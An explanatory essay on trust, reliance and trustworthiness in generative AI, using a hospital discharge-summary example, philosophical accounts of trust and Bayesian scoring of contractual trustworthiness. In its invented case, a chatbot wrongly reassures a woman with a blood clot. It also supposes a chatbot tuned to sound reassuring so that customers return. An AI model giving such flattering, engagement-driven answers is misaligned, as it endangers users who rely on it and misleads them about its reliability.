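# Trust in Generative AI Systems and How Their Trustworthiness Is Evaluated

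## What do trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean for a generative AI system?

Trust in a generative AI system is the attitude of a person who expects the system to do a certain thing and accepts the harm that follows if it does not. Generative AI systems are programs that produce new text, images, sound or video on request; chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best known. Trustworthiness is the system's ability and, where this applies, disposition to do what people trust it to do. People can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants, and both mismatches cause problems. Most of the vocabulary for discussing trust in these systems comes from engineers and psychologists, who have studied such mismatches in decision aids and control rooms since the 1980s, and from philosophers and management scholars, who have studied trust between people.

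Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let a language model, a program that generates text, draft its discharge summaries. A discharge summary records the test results, diagnoses and treatment from a patient's stay, along with the follow-up that somebody has to arrange. Clinicians usually compile it by hand from an electronic record, about 80% of which is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, which describes a drafting system at a network of five London hospitals. The work is slow, and a model could take over much of it. Whether the hospital should trust the model depends on exactly what task it would be given.

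### Trust has an object and a price

Most philosophers treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this form from Russell Hardin and also gives Annette Baier's variant, in which A trusts B with something A values. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, you might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Some philosophers object that "A trusts B" is the more basic notion. Paul Faulkner argues that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task, and Domenicucci and Holton add that hardly anyone analyses love as loving a person for some particular service.

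The objection may well hold for infants and mothers, but it is weak for software because evidence about software is specific to each task. A doctor who trusts a drafting system might expect it to list every drug correctly, to keep records confidential, or just to be running at five in the afternoon, and good evidence for one of these is hardly evidence for the others.

Trust also requires that A has something to lose. If B's performance were guaranteed, A would not need to trust B. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue that the person who trusts must see the bad outcome as both undesirable and possible, though not certain. They give the example of an AI system's credit score. The loan officer who uses the score risks lending to a borrower who defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan he deserved or charged a higher interest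 rate on it. The same score therefore involves two relations of trust, and an over-cautious score could work tolerably for the officer but fail the applicant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, past some threshold, the more one monitors and constrains another party, the less one trusts it. A doctor who compares every line of a system's draft with the patient's record trusts the system to save her some typing, but hardly trusts it to be accurate.

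### Reliance, trustworthiness and distrust

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. People often rely on what they do not trust. bidt's *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human-AI interaction*, a post from a German research institute for digital technology, describes an employee who must deliver a promotional video by the next day and has little idea how to make one, so she generates it with an AI tool and publishes it under her own name. The deadline explains her conduct at least as well as trust does. The same post cites a 2025 global survey by Gillespie and colleagues, which found that AI use had risen since 2022 while reported trust had fallen. The number of doctors who use a drafting tool is therefore little evidence of whether they trust it, and no evidence of whether it is trustworthy.

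Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explain the gap between trust and reliance by treating trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the machine can also affect the action, so an operator may trust a machine and still leave it off. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke that supports this account. Information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

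Trust and trustworthiness can also diverge. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Rich developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, she would trust it just as much. They also cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

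To distrust someone is to believe that they may let you down and to choose not to depend on them for that reason, which is more than a lack of trust. You can decide not to ask a colleague for help because she is busy, without distrusting her. In the hospital, a doctor who has never seen the drafting system neither trusts nor distrusts it. A doctor who has found an invented dose in a draft and has gone back to writing her own summaries distrusts it.

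### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The standard account of what makes a party seem trustworthy comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In Lee and See's chain, that willingness is an intention and comes directly after trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman trace trust to the truster's propensity to trust and to three perceived qualities of the other party.

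- Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence in some domain. It is specific: an employee whom everyone trusts with technical analysis may be the wrong person to telephone an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the truster, profit aside.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

These qualities can vary independently. A mentor who is able and principled but feels no attachment to a junior employee might use her confession of a mistake to benefit the company at her expense, and a kind mentor without ability could wreck her career. Predictability can't replace any of these qualities. When employees can predict that a manager will punish whoever brings bad news, they keep the news to themselves.

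Ability applies easily to a language model, but benevolence and integrity do not. Mayer and colleagues defined trust for a party that the truster perceives as acting with volition, and bidt notes that users attribute good intentions and principles to AI systems that objectively have neither. Lee and See adapt the three concepts for machines. They replace ability with performance, which is what the automation does and how reliably; integrity with process, which is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation; and benevolence with purpose, which is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. The adaptation is workable, but purpose still concerns human intentions, and philosophers dispute whether a person's attitude to the machine itself, based on its performance and process, is trust or only reliance.

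### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. They are mainly concerned with how well a person's level of trust matches the automation's capability. When the two match, trust is calibrated. Trust that exceeds capability leads to overreliance, which they call misuse, while trust that falls short leads to disuse, the rejection of a machine that would have helped. Lee and See call this shortfall "distrust", a narrower and more technical use of the word than the philosophers'.

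Their cases show the consequences of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Besides a correct average level of trust, Lee and See ask for resolution and specificity. Resolution means that large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust. Specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and follows changes over time. A doctor whose trust is specific might accept a draft's list of diagnoses but check its list of drugs, and start checking the diagnoses too when the hospital changes its record system. People inclined to trust automation are not necessarily poorly calibrated. In a 1993 experiment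 that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. The result surprised the field, and it suggests that a hospital should not assume its sceptics will be its best checkers.

### How a generative system produces its answer

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Software picks one, usually with some randomness that favours the likelier candidates, appends it to the text and runs the function again, until it reaches a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer w₁ … wₙ to a request r is thus a product:

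P(w₁ | r) × P(w₂ | r, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | r, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

No term in this product represents truth. Developers set the function's parameters, often billions of numbers, by training. They first adjust the parameters so that the function gives a high probability to whatever token comes next in a vast stock of existing text. Then they train it further on sample answers, human ratings and automatic checks, which make helpful and correct answers more likely. Both stages make true statements more likely, and sometimes false ones with familiar wording too. Because of the random choice, the same request can also yield different summaries.

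A system deployed in a hospital usually combines a model with standing instructions, filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and a search step that fetches documents and places them in the model's input. It sometimes also includes tools such as a calculator or a database query. The London team gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a patient's clinical notes and structured templates, and had it write two sections of the summary: the clinical account and the plan with requested actions. If a system uses a search step and that step misses a laboratory report, even the best model cannot summarise the report. Trustworthiness for a task therefore depends on the whole system, and changing any part can change it.

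### Why such systems are hard to judge

A summary has no single right answer, since two good doctors would write different ones. Evaluators must therefore decide what to measure before they can score it, whereas a bank can check a credit score against who repaid. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports one such evaluation, done at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. The model's summaries were less complete (4.50 against 5.00 on a five-point scale), more concise by the same margin, and about as correct. The total scores did not differ significantly.

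The same clinicians also recorded whether they trusted each summary. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They trusted 11.6% of the model's versions only in part and rejected 3.1%. A hospital that looked only at the totals would have judged the two equal. Strictly speaking, these are judgements of trustworthiness rather than of trust, because the reviewers had nothing to lose if a summary was wrong.

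Fluency adds to the difficulty. A hesitation or clumsy gap in a colleague's note may be a sign that the writer was unsure. A language model can state a wrong dose as smoothly as a right one, so a reader can find the error only by going back to the record. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had to check summaries of 100 emergency visits against the record, section by section, for inaccuracies and hallucinations (content the model made up).

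They had good reason to separate the sections, because a system's ability is uneven. Jacovi and colleagues describe a medical classifier that performs well on cases similar to its training data and poorly on cases with rarer features, although the task looks the same to the user. A drafting system might likewise summarize a routine two-day admission well but omit a change of medication in the middle of a six-week stay. Lee and See's graph shows capability on a single axis. A language model would need a separate graph for each kind of patient and each part of the summary, and doctors aren't given those graphs.

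### Who stands to lose in the hospital

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, sorts failures into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. An omission is something in the record that the summary leaves out, such as a scan due in six weeks. An unsupported assertion is something in the summary that has no basis in the record, such as an allergy the record never mentions. A contradiction is a conflict between the two, such as different doses of the same drug.

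The patient bears the physical harm. Her next doctor may never order the scan, or may avoid a drug she needs. She is the worst placed to judge the summary because she may not know that a model wrote the draft, and she seldom has the full record to compare it with. She would have good grounds to trust the summary only if she knew that somebody competent had checked it, and what they had checked it against.

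The doctor who signs the draft risks harming her patient and being held responsible for it. She needs to know where such drafts tend to fail and which failures she will catch by reading them. Contradictions and invented facts are visible in the draft, but a doctor who does not remember the case can find an omission only by rereading the record, which is the work the system was supposed to save her.

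A fault in the system can recur in every ward, so the hospital faces a risk across all its patients at once, and it could also lose money and reputation. It needs error rates from its own records and departments, compared with those of the summaries its doctors already write. In the Dutch study, 13 of the 292 physician-written summaries also failed to win the trust of both reviewers. The hospital also needs to know whether the system will stay the same after testing, which may depend on a developer that can replace the model at any time.

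## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Philosophers who dispute whether people can trust machines all accept that people rely on them. Most think trust is reliance with something added, but they disagree about what has to be added and whether software could supply it.

An invented case makes the positions easier to compare. A woman goes home after an operation, and a few days later one of her calves is swollen and sore. She describes it to a general-purpose chatbot, which answers that she has probably strained a muscle and does not need a doctor. She has a blood clot. Part of it breaks off and lodges in her lung, and she nearly dies. Most people would say that somebody has wronged her, but the accounts of trust differ on who wronged her and what makes it a wrong.

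### Goodwill and commitment

The usual test for separating trust from reliance dates from 1986, when Baier pointed out in *Trust and Antitrust* that people often keep relying on others they no longer trust. After somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may still buy there because they have no choice, and because they expect the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They are then counting on other people's fear, whereas trust, for Baier, means counting on their goodwill. When things go wrong, a person who trusted may have been betrayed, while a person who merely relied is only disappointed. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have felt disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

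By this test, the chatbot did not betray the woman, because it had no goodwill towards her. She can still be disappointed in it, as she might be in a thermometer that read too low.

Another element of Baier's account fits chatbots rather well. When you trust someone with something you value, you usually leave them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped that discretion, even if she meant well. A thermometer has no discretion, but the woman left open which causes the chatbot's answer would consider and how urgent it would sound. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* follows a similar proposal by the philosopher Philip Nickel, that trusting a medical AI system means giving it discretionary authority over questions such as a diagnosis. On that view, the woman did trust the chatbot, and her trust was misplaced. That doesn't mean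 the chatbot wronged her, because it can have discretion without having a duty.

Katherine Hawley thought that commitment, not goodwill, distinguishes trust from mere reliance. On her account, to trust someone is to rely on them to keep a commitment. In her example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, someone regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is a bad judge of quantities. A colleague comes to rely on her for the leftovers, but she never undertook to feed him, so he has no complaint on the day she finishes her lunch. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis quote Hawley as saying that commitments may be implicit or explicit, and that a role or outside circumstances can confer them. The account works well in medicine, where a surgeon who feels nothing for a patient still has commitments to her.

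Under Hawley's account, the woman's case depends partly on facts that can be looked up. The company behind the chatbot can make commitments, even though the chatbot itself cannot. If the company advertised the chatbot as a source of health advice, it made a commitment and broke it. If its terms of use include a disclaimer that the answers are not medical advice, the company will reply that it made no such commitment. But circumstances can also create commitments, and the company arguably made one by offering a product that answers questions about symptoms the way a doctor would.

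### The case that trust in AI is a category error

In 2019 the European Commission presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the work of an expert group with 52 members. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the central idea that same week. In an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", on the ground that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. (He still rated the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.) Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who reject the objection, set out the argument behind it:

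1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations, towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems lack motivations, goodwill and moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If the argument is sound, calling a system untrustworthy is also a category mistake, like calling a number pale.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI can be relied on but not trusted. He divides trust between people into five components. When A trusts B, A is confident that B will do something, believes that B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what B does. A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and A expects B to act from a certain motive, which some philosophers take to be goodwill and others a sense of what B ought to do. According to Ryan, AI systems can meet the first three conditions, but they cannot betray anyone,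 because only full moral agents can, and they have no motive of either kind, because nothing matters to them.

On a "rational" account, trust is a well-founded prediction, and the trusted party's motives are irrelevant. AI systems can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan denies that the account describes trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict how he will behave, but they do not trust him. People also grant amnesties to, and sign peace treaties with, parties who have broken faith before, so they can trust others despite a discouraging record.

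These examples are convincing about people, but it is less clear that they apply to machines. The staff have reason to worry about what their employer would do if the sanctions went away, but nobody has that worry about a thermometer. There is also a version of the rational account that requires more than prediction. Zanotti and colleagues describe a proposal by Ferrario and colleagues, who define trust in a medical AI system as a doctor's willingness to rely on it without gathering further information about its capabilities. On this definition, a doctor who is still monitoring the system relies on it without trusting it. It is hard to settle whether this difference is enough to count as trust. As Zanotti and colleagues observe, the two sides disagree about which relationships are cases of trust, so neither can refute the other with an example.

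Ryan wrote about narrow AI, built for limited tasks, and described its emotional reactions as pre-defined and programmed. That description fits a language model poorly, because no programmer wrote the chatbot's sentence about the strained muscle. The model generated it using parameters set by training. But the objection depends only on the premise that the woman's health does not matter to the chatbot, and there is no good evidence that it does. Ryan would hold that the people who developed or deployed the system breached her trust if they lacked adequate procedures to prevent such an answer.

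### The argument from determinism

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues from computer science that a model is a tool. The model is a mathematical function, and a working system that adds other processing to it is again a function, *f*, from input data to output data. The random choice of words does not change this, because the software generates it from a starting number, the seed. If the seed counts as part of the input, then

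y = f(x, s)

where x is everything else that the system receives, s is the seed and y is the answer. The same x and s give the same y wherever and however often anyone runs the program. Nobody can rerun a human being like this. Shen concludes that a model has no more moral agency than a sword, and that theories of trust between people do not fit it. One such theory, ABI+, adds predictability to the ability, benevolence and integrity that Mayer and colleagues identified. Benevolence and integrity make sense only for a moral agent, so Shen discards them. That leaves ability, which is what the tool can do, and predictability, which is how consistently it does it.

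Shen also cites research on how trust develops. Trust between people tends to shift from observed reliability towards faith as they get to know one another, whereas trust in automation tends to begin as over-optimistic faith and later rest on performance. If the woman was new to the chatbot when she asked it about her calf, she probably trusted it too much.

The argument is weakest where it infers a lack of agency from determinism. Philosophers have long debated whether human choices are also determined, and many hold that people would be responsible for them even if they were. Shen answers on practical grounds that humans effectively have free will relative to each other. But the ability to rerun a system reflects how much control experimenters have over it and does not settle whether anything matters to the system. The conclusion that a model is a mere tool therefore seems to need Ryan's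 premise about motives, which the mathematics does not establish.

Determinism does help evaluators, who can learn how a system behaves by running it repeatedly, but Shen accepts that this depends on control over the input. The woman could not choose the seed, and she probably never saw the company's standing instructions, which were also part of the input. For her, the chatbot was therefore not a repeatable function in any useful sense.

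Discarding benevolence and integrity can also leave out the reason a machine gave a bad answer. Lee and See kept machine counterparts of both, which they called purpose and process. Suppose the company had tuned the chatbot to sound reassuring so that customers would come back. An account of the chatbot's ability and predictability would cover its bad answer but not that motive. Shen assigns such cases to "human-AI-human trust", the separate relation between a user and whoever deploys the tool. On this analysis, the chatbot was a bad tool for what the woman needed, and the people who offered it to her are responsible for any wrong.

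### Arguments for keeping the word

People often feel that they trust these systems, and some are indignant when the systems fail. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis mention an American couple who sued Google after its navigation app led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them, although navigation apps do not claim to protect users from robbery. They attribute such reactions to what the philosopher Richard Holton calls the "participant stance", which means treating someone as a person who can deserve praise or blame. Voice assistants encourage this stance because they converse, rarely indicate uncertainty, and perform so many functions that a user could hardly say which one she is relying on.

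Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Ryan discusses, allows for a "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to people as social others. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. Their views are closer than they seem, since misplaced trust is still trust, at least as an attitude. The woman may well have trusted the chatbot in that sense. Her trust could not place the chatbot under an obligation to her, but it does count against the company if its designers gave the chatbot a caring manner to produce that trust.

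Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an AI system itself has obligations, which come from its function. A heart is supposed to pump blood, and one that doesn't is defective, even though it never intended anything. An AI system also has a function, which comes partly from what its designers built it to do, and Simion and Kelp consider the system trustworthy if it meets the obligations this function creates. Their account avoids premise 1 of the category-error argument because such obligations don't require motives.

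The proposal is easier to apply to the hospital's drafting system, which has a written purpose, than to a general-purpose chatbot, whose function could be to give true answers, to satisfy the customer, or to hold a conversation. If its function is to inform people truthfully, the chatbot failed in its obligation to the woman. Even then, "obligation" means less than it does between people. A failing heart falls short of a standard without wronging the patient, and the chatbot likewise seems not to have wronged the woman.

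Another way to justify speaking of trust in a system is to derive it from trust in the system's makers. Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust*, begin with an older definition of trust as a decision to delegate something important to another party, human or artificial. This definition doesn't require goodwill, so it covers chatbots. But they argue that chatbots undermine several of its assumptions. People used to extend a default level of trust to others, but a professor who teaches online may now reasonably doubt every student until there is evidence that a person wrote the essays. The definition also assumed that each party could tell whether the other was human, but one company employee sent 25 million dollars to fraudsters after a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Finally,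 it assumed that software would represent risk and trust explicitly, which a language model typically does not do.

Wolf and colleagues respond by adding the developers and the training data to the trust relation. On their account, a person who trusts a chatbot also trusts its developers, perhaps without being aware of it. Baier too accepts that trust can be unconscious. The woman therefore trusted the company's developers, although she never thought about them, and they are the ones who let her down.

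Philosophers also dispute whether a company, as opposed to its employees, can betray anyone. Hawley doubted it. According to *Trusting groups* (2023), she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups. If she was right, the woman could say only that particular employees had betrayed her, and she would have trouble finding out which ones. *Trusting groups* defends trust in groups with an account that, like Hawley's, is based on commitments. This view seems better, at least for explicit commitments, because companies make promises in their own name and courts hold them to those promises.

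### What turns on the answer

Even Simion and Kelp's account, the most generous to machines, does not imply that the chatbot wronged the woman, but people may treat it as if it did. Andreas Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for its actions. Ryan replies that companies must answer for their products even when the products behave in ways the designers did not intend. It would be absurd, he thinks, for a carmaker to disown a crash because the car had made its own decision. He fears that calling AI trustworthy makes such excuses easier, and *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) similarly warns that the term may lead people to assign responsibility to agents that cannot bear it. But calling something trustworthy does not in itself shift responsibility to it. An engineer can call a bridge trustworthy and still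 be liable if it falls. Whether the word makes users or courts judge companies less harshly is an empirical question.

Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Zanotti and colleagues object that "reliable" leaves out too much. The European guidelines list seven requirements, and accuracy and resilience to attack fall under just one of them, technical robustness and safety. The others include human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of skin cancer detection programs, some of which perform very well in tests but significantly worse on dark skin. They propose a separate notion of trust for AI systems. Like trust between people, it involves reliability, vulnerability and some ethical assurance beyond reliability, but the assurance comes from features such as fairness and transparency instead of goodwill.

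Part of this assurance is reliability. A skin-cancer detector that fails on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, though its average performance hid the failure. Shen argues more generally that fairness, privacy and other desirable properties should be stated as behaviours that evaluators can measure. Human oversight and accountability are harder to treat this way because they are arrangements among people. Testing the chatbot's answers could not establish whether anyone at the company reviews its medical errors or would compensate the woman.

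"Trustworthy AI" can therefore mean more than "reliable AI", but mostly when "AI" includes the organisation that runs the system. AI guidelines seldom make this clear. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, finds that they lump together trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology. The hospital needs different evidence for these kinds of trust. It can use error rates from its own records to assess the accuracy of the drafts, but it has to check its contracts and staff rota to find out who will correct a faulty draft and who will answer to the patient for it.

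## What is contractual trust, and how is contractual trustworthiness scored?

The hospital cannot use error rates to decide whether to trust the drafting system until somebody specifies which errors matter and how many are acceptable. Researchers call this kind of specification a contract, in a non-legal sense. It names a behaviour and the conditions under which the system has to maintain it. Contractual trust is trust that the system will fulfil the contract, and contractual trustworthiness is how likely it is to do so, given the available evidence.

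### Trusting a system to keep a contract

The idea comes from Hawley's view that trust is reliance on a commitment, which the philosopher Jonathan Tallant developed further. Jacovi and colleagues adapt it to AI with two definitions:

- A model M is trustworthy to a contract C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- A person H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.

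One account holds that all human trust in AI is contractual, even when it seems more general. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell when it is correct. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right only half the time overall but is usually right about some groups of applicants. A loan officer who learns which groups these are can trust the model about them, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

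People often leave the contract unstated. The woman with the swollen calf assumed the chatbot would send her to a doctor if she needed one, and the company may never have tested whether it would. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state their contracts explicitly to prevent such misunderstandings. They prefer the word "contract" partly because it implies the developer has an obligation.

### Warranted trust

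Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. A person's trust that a model will maintain a contract is warranted if changing the model's ability to maintain it would, at least in theory, change the person's trust.

A user who trusts a model for its polished interface, and would trust it just as much if it got worse, has unwarranted trust by this definition, even if the model works well. A doctor who checks ten drafts a month against the record and adjusts her trust to what she finds has warranted trust, because she would eventually notice if the model got worse. Experimenters can apply the same test by altering a model and measuring whether people's trust changes accordingly.

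Sociologists usually judge trust between people by its outcome, so B was trustworthy if B did not betray A. That can be unfair to someone who was able and willing to help but fell ill. Jacovi and colleagues think they can use a stricter, causal definition for AI because a model has no intentions and its capabilities are well defined. The claim about capabilities is optimistic for a language model, because its performance varies across kinds of patients and evaluators see only a sample of its drafts. Evaluators need a way to express how sure they are that the model can maintain a contract.

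### Shen's formula

Shen provides one. In slightly simplified notation, a contract has three parts:

C = (D, {T₁, …, Tₖ}, S)

The data distribution D gives the inputs the system will face and how often each kind occurs. Each task T is a computation that runs the system on inputs and measures some property of its behaviour. The success function S takes these measurements and returns 1 if the system has fulfilled the contract and 0 otherwise.

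Suppose the hospital will accept the drafting system only if fewer than 1% of its summaries list a drug that is not in the patient's record. D is then the mix of records the hospital will ask it to summarize. The only task compares the drugs in a summary with those in the record, and S returns 1 if the comparison finds an invented drug in fewer than 1% of summaries.

The contractual trustworthiness score is

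P( S(f, {T₁, …, Tₖ}, D) = 1 | B )

where f is the system and B is all the evidence about its behaviour. In words, the score is the probability that the system fulfils the contract, given the evidence.

Shen calls this a subjective likelihood. The system's true rate of invented drugs across D is either below 1% or not, and the score is an evaluator's confidence that it is below 1%. Two hospitals with the same patients but different evidence could give the same system different scores without either making a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues instead treat trustworthiness as the capability itself, which does not depend on what anybody knows.

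Researchers also use the word "trust" for measures that involve no contract. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) rates the trustworthiness of each token by how typical it would be of an "expert" model's output. The method can work without knowing the right answer, which helps when the data is unlabelled. But "aspirin" is a typical word in the summary of a heart attack whether or not the patient received any, so a high rating would not show that the hospital's contract holds.

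### Behaviour certificates

The evidence B consists of what Shen calls behaviour certificates, each of which pairs a piece of evidence with the conclusion it supports about the model's behaviour. Some come from running the model. For example, evaluators might measure its error on new data and conclude that it will make about as many errors on similar data. Others come from the model's design, such as a proof that a network's architecture prevents the order of the inputs from affecting the output. Certificates can also be negative. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis finds that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the presence of a spoon, so it will probably fail on sauce without one.

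How an evaluator turns certificates into a score depends on whether the contract is accessible. If the hospital can draw plenty of cases from D and carry out the task on each, it can estimate the system's performance on the contract directly, for example by checking drafts for 200 of its own former patients. If it has no such cases, or has not settled what it wants, it must infer that performance from other data or other tasks. For example, it might predict the rate of invented drugs from another hospital's results or from a medical examination that the model passed. Shen recommends estimating wherever possible and keeping expectations pessimistic, because models often learn shortcuts that work in training but fail elsewhere.

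Shen proposes grading each certificate from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Correctness is how well the conclusion follows from the evidence, relevance is how closely the certificate bears on the contract, and understandability is how easily people can follow the evidence, reasoning and conclusion. A mathematical proof might get 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance and understandability to laypeople. A test on data held back from training might get 4 on all three.

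Correctness and relevance can conflict. Some developers of early medical models tested them on patients at hospital A and wrongly concluded that they would work at hospital B. Limiting the conclusion to hospital A makes the certificate more correct but less relevant to a contract at hospital B. Someone still has to judge how well the result applies to hospital B. The grades are not part of Shen's formula, so a 4 for relevance does not correspond to any particular probability.

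A certificate's reliability also depends on the person or system that produced its evidence. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) acknowledges that this is true even of certificates with formal proofs. One of its certificates measures how much an output changes when a model paraphrases the request. If the paraphrasing is poor, the certificate can report the measured change correctly and still mislead.

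### Scoring the hospital's contract

Suppose the hospital checks 200 summaries, drawn at random from its own mix of patients, and finds no invented drug. The observed error rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. The usual textbook error bar is no help. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that its width depends on the standard error

√( r(1 − r) / n )

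where r is the observed rate and n is the sample size. When r is 0, the error bar has no width, as if the hospital were certain. They recommend, among other methods, a simple Bayesian calculation, which can also supply Shen's score.

The calculation starts from a prior, a statement of how probable each possible error rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable, so it gives only a 1% chance that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate is θ, the probability of n clean summaries in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. After the test, the probability of each θ is proportional to this quantity, and adding up the share that lies below 1% gives

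score = 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

For 200 clean summaries the score is 0.867, and for 500 it is 0.993. A single invented drug among the 200 would have reduced the score to 0.60. (How many summaries a hospital needs to check for rarer failures is a question in itself.)

The prior affects the result. A hospital that began as confident as if it had already seen 100 clean summaries would start at 0.64 and reach 0.951 after the same 200. Because it is hard to justify choosing one prior over another, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of plausible priors and reports the range of results. With these two priors, the hospital's range would be 0.867 to 0.951. A vendor and a sceptical doctor could both accept that range without agreeing on a prior.

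The evidence may also have come from somewhere else. Suppose the 200 clean summaries are from another hospital, and the evaluators judge it 60% likely that the result carries over to their own. If it does, the score is 0.867. If it does not, they have learned nothing and are back at the prior's 0.01. The score is then

0.6 × 0.867 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.52

This is little better than an even chance, and most of the drop comes from the 60%, which somebody had to guess. Checking 200 more summaries at the other hospital would hardly help, because even perfect results there could not raise the score above about 0.60. Checking local summaries would help much more.

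Errors by the checkers also affect the score. If the checkers notice only 80% of invented drugs, the 200 summaries that appear clean count for less, and the score falls from 0.867 to 0.80.

The sample also has to match D. Suppose the system invents a drug in 0.5% of summaries for short stays and 10% of those for long stays, and one patient in ten has a long stay. Overall, 1.45% of summaries contain an invented drug, so the system breaks the contract. Evaluators who tested only the simpler, shorter records would probably conclude that it passed. Even a system that fulfilled the contract on average could perform badly for long-stay patients, whose families would care about a different D, one made up of long stays.

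Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a different measure of success, taken from software engineering. They define reliability as the probability that a system will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure, under the expected pattern of use. After 200 clean summaries and with the uniform prior, the probability that the next m summaries are also clean is

201 / (201 + m)

For the next 100 summaries, this figure is about 0.67. It may be more useful than the score to a ward that wants to know what will happen this month. The score suits a hospital setting a long-term standard.

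Both calculations assume that the summaries are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to systems that start each task afresh, because memory or tools can let one result affect the next. A hospital could violate this assumption without noticing. If a doctor signs a draft that contains an invented drug, the drug enters the patient's record. At the next admission, the system may copy it into a new summary, and a check against the record will miss the error.

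### From scores to human involvement

A system that never mentioned any drugs would fulfil the hospital's contract perfectly. The hospital therefore needs more contracts, such as one requiring that fewer than 1% of summaries omit a follow-up test the record calls for. Suppose the hospital checks 500 summaries and finds no invented drugs but three missing tests. By the same method, the first contract scores 0.993 and the second 0.74. Their average, 0.87, is not an accurate score for either contract.

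In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid such averages when they evaluate AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions. They report five properties separately: reliability, robustness, safety, social and ethical alignment, and operational integrity (which includes recovering from failures and leaving an auditable record). They combine these into one number only for a particular deployment, with weights chosen to reflect its priorities, so a hospital and an insurer could reasonably rank the same two systems differently.

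Shen recommends using the scores for many contracts, together with an analysis of the risks and consequences, to decide how much to involve humans. The options fall on Sheridan and Verplanck's ten-level scale, which runs from human control to full independence. In the hospital, a doctor might write the summary and ask the system for suggestions, approve each draft before it goes out, or have an hour to stop a draft before it goes out automatically.

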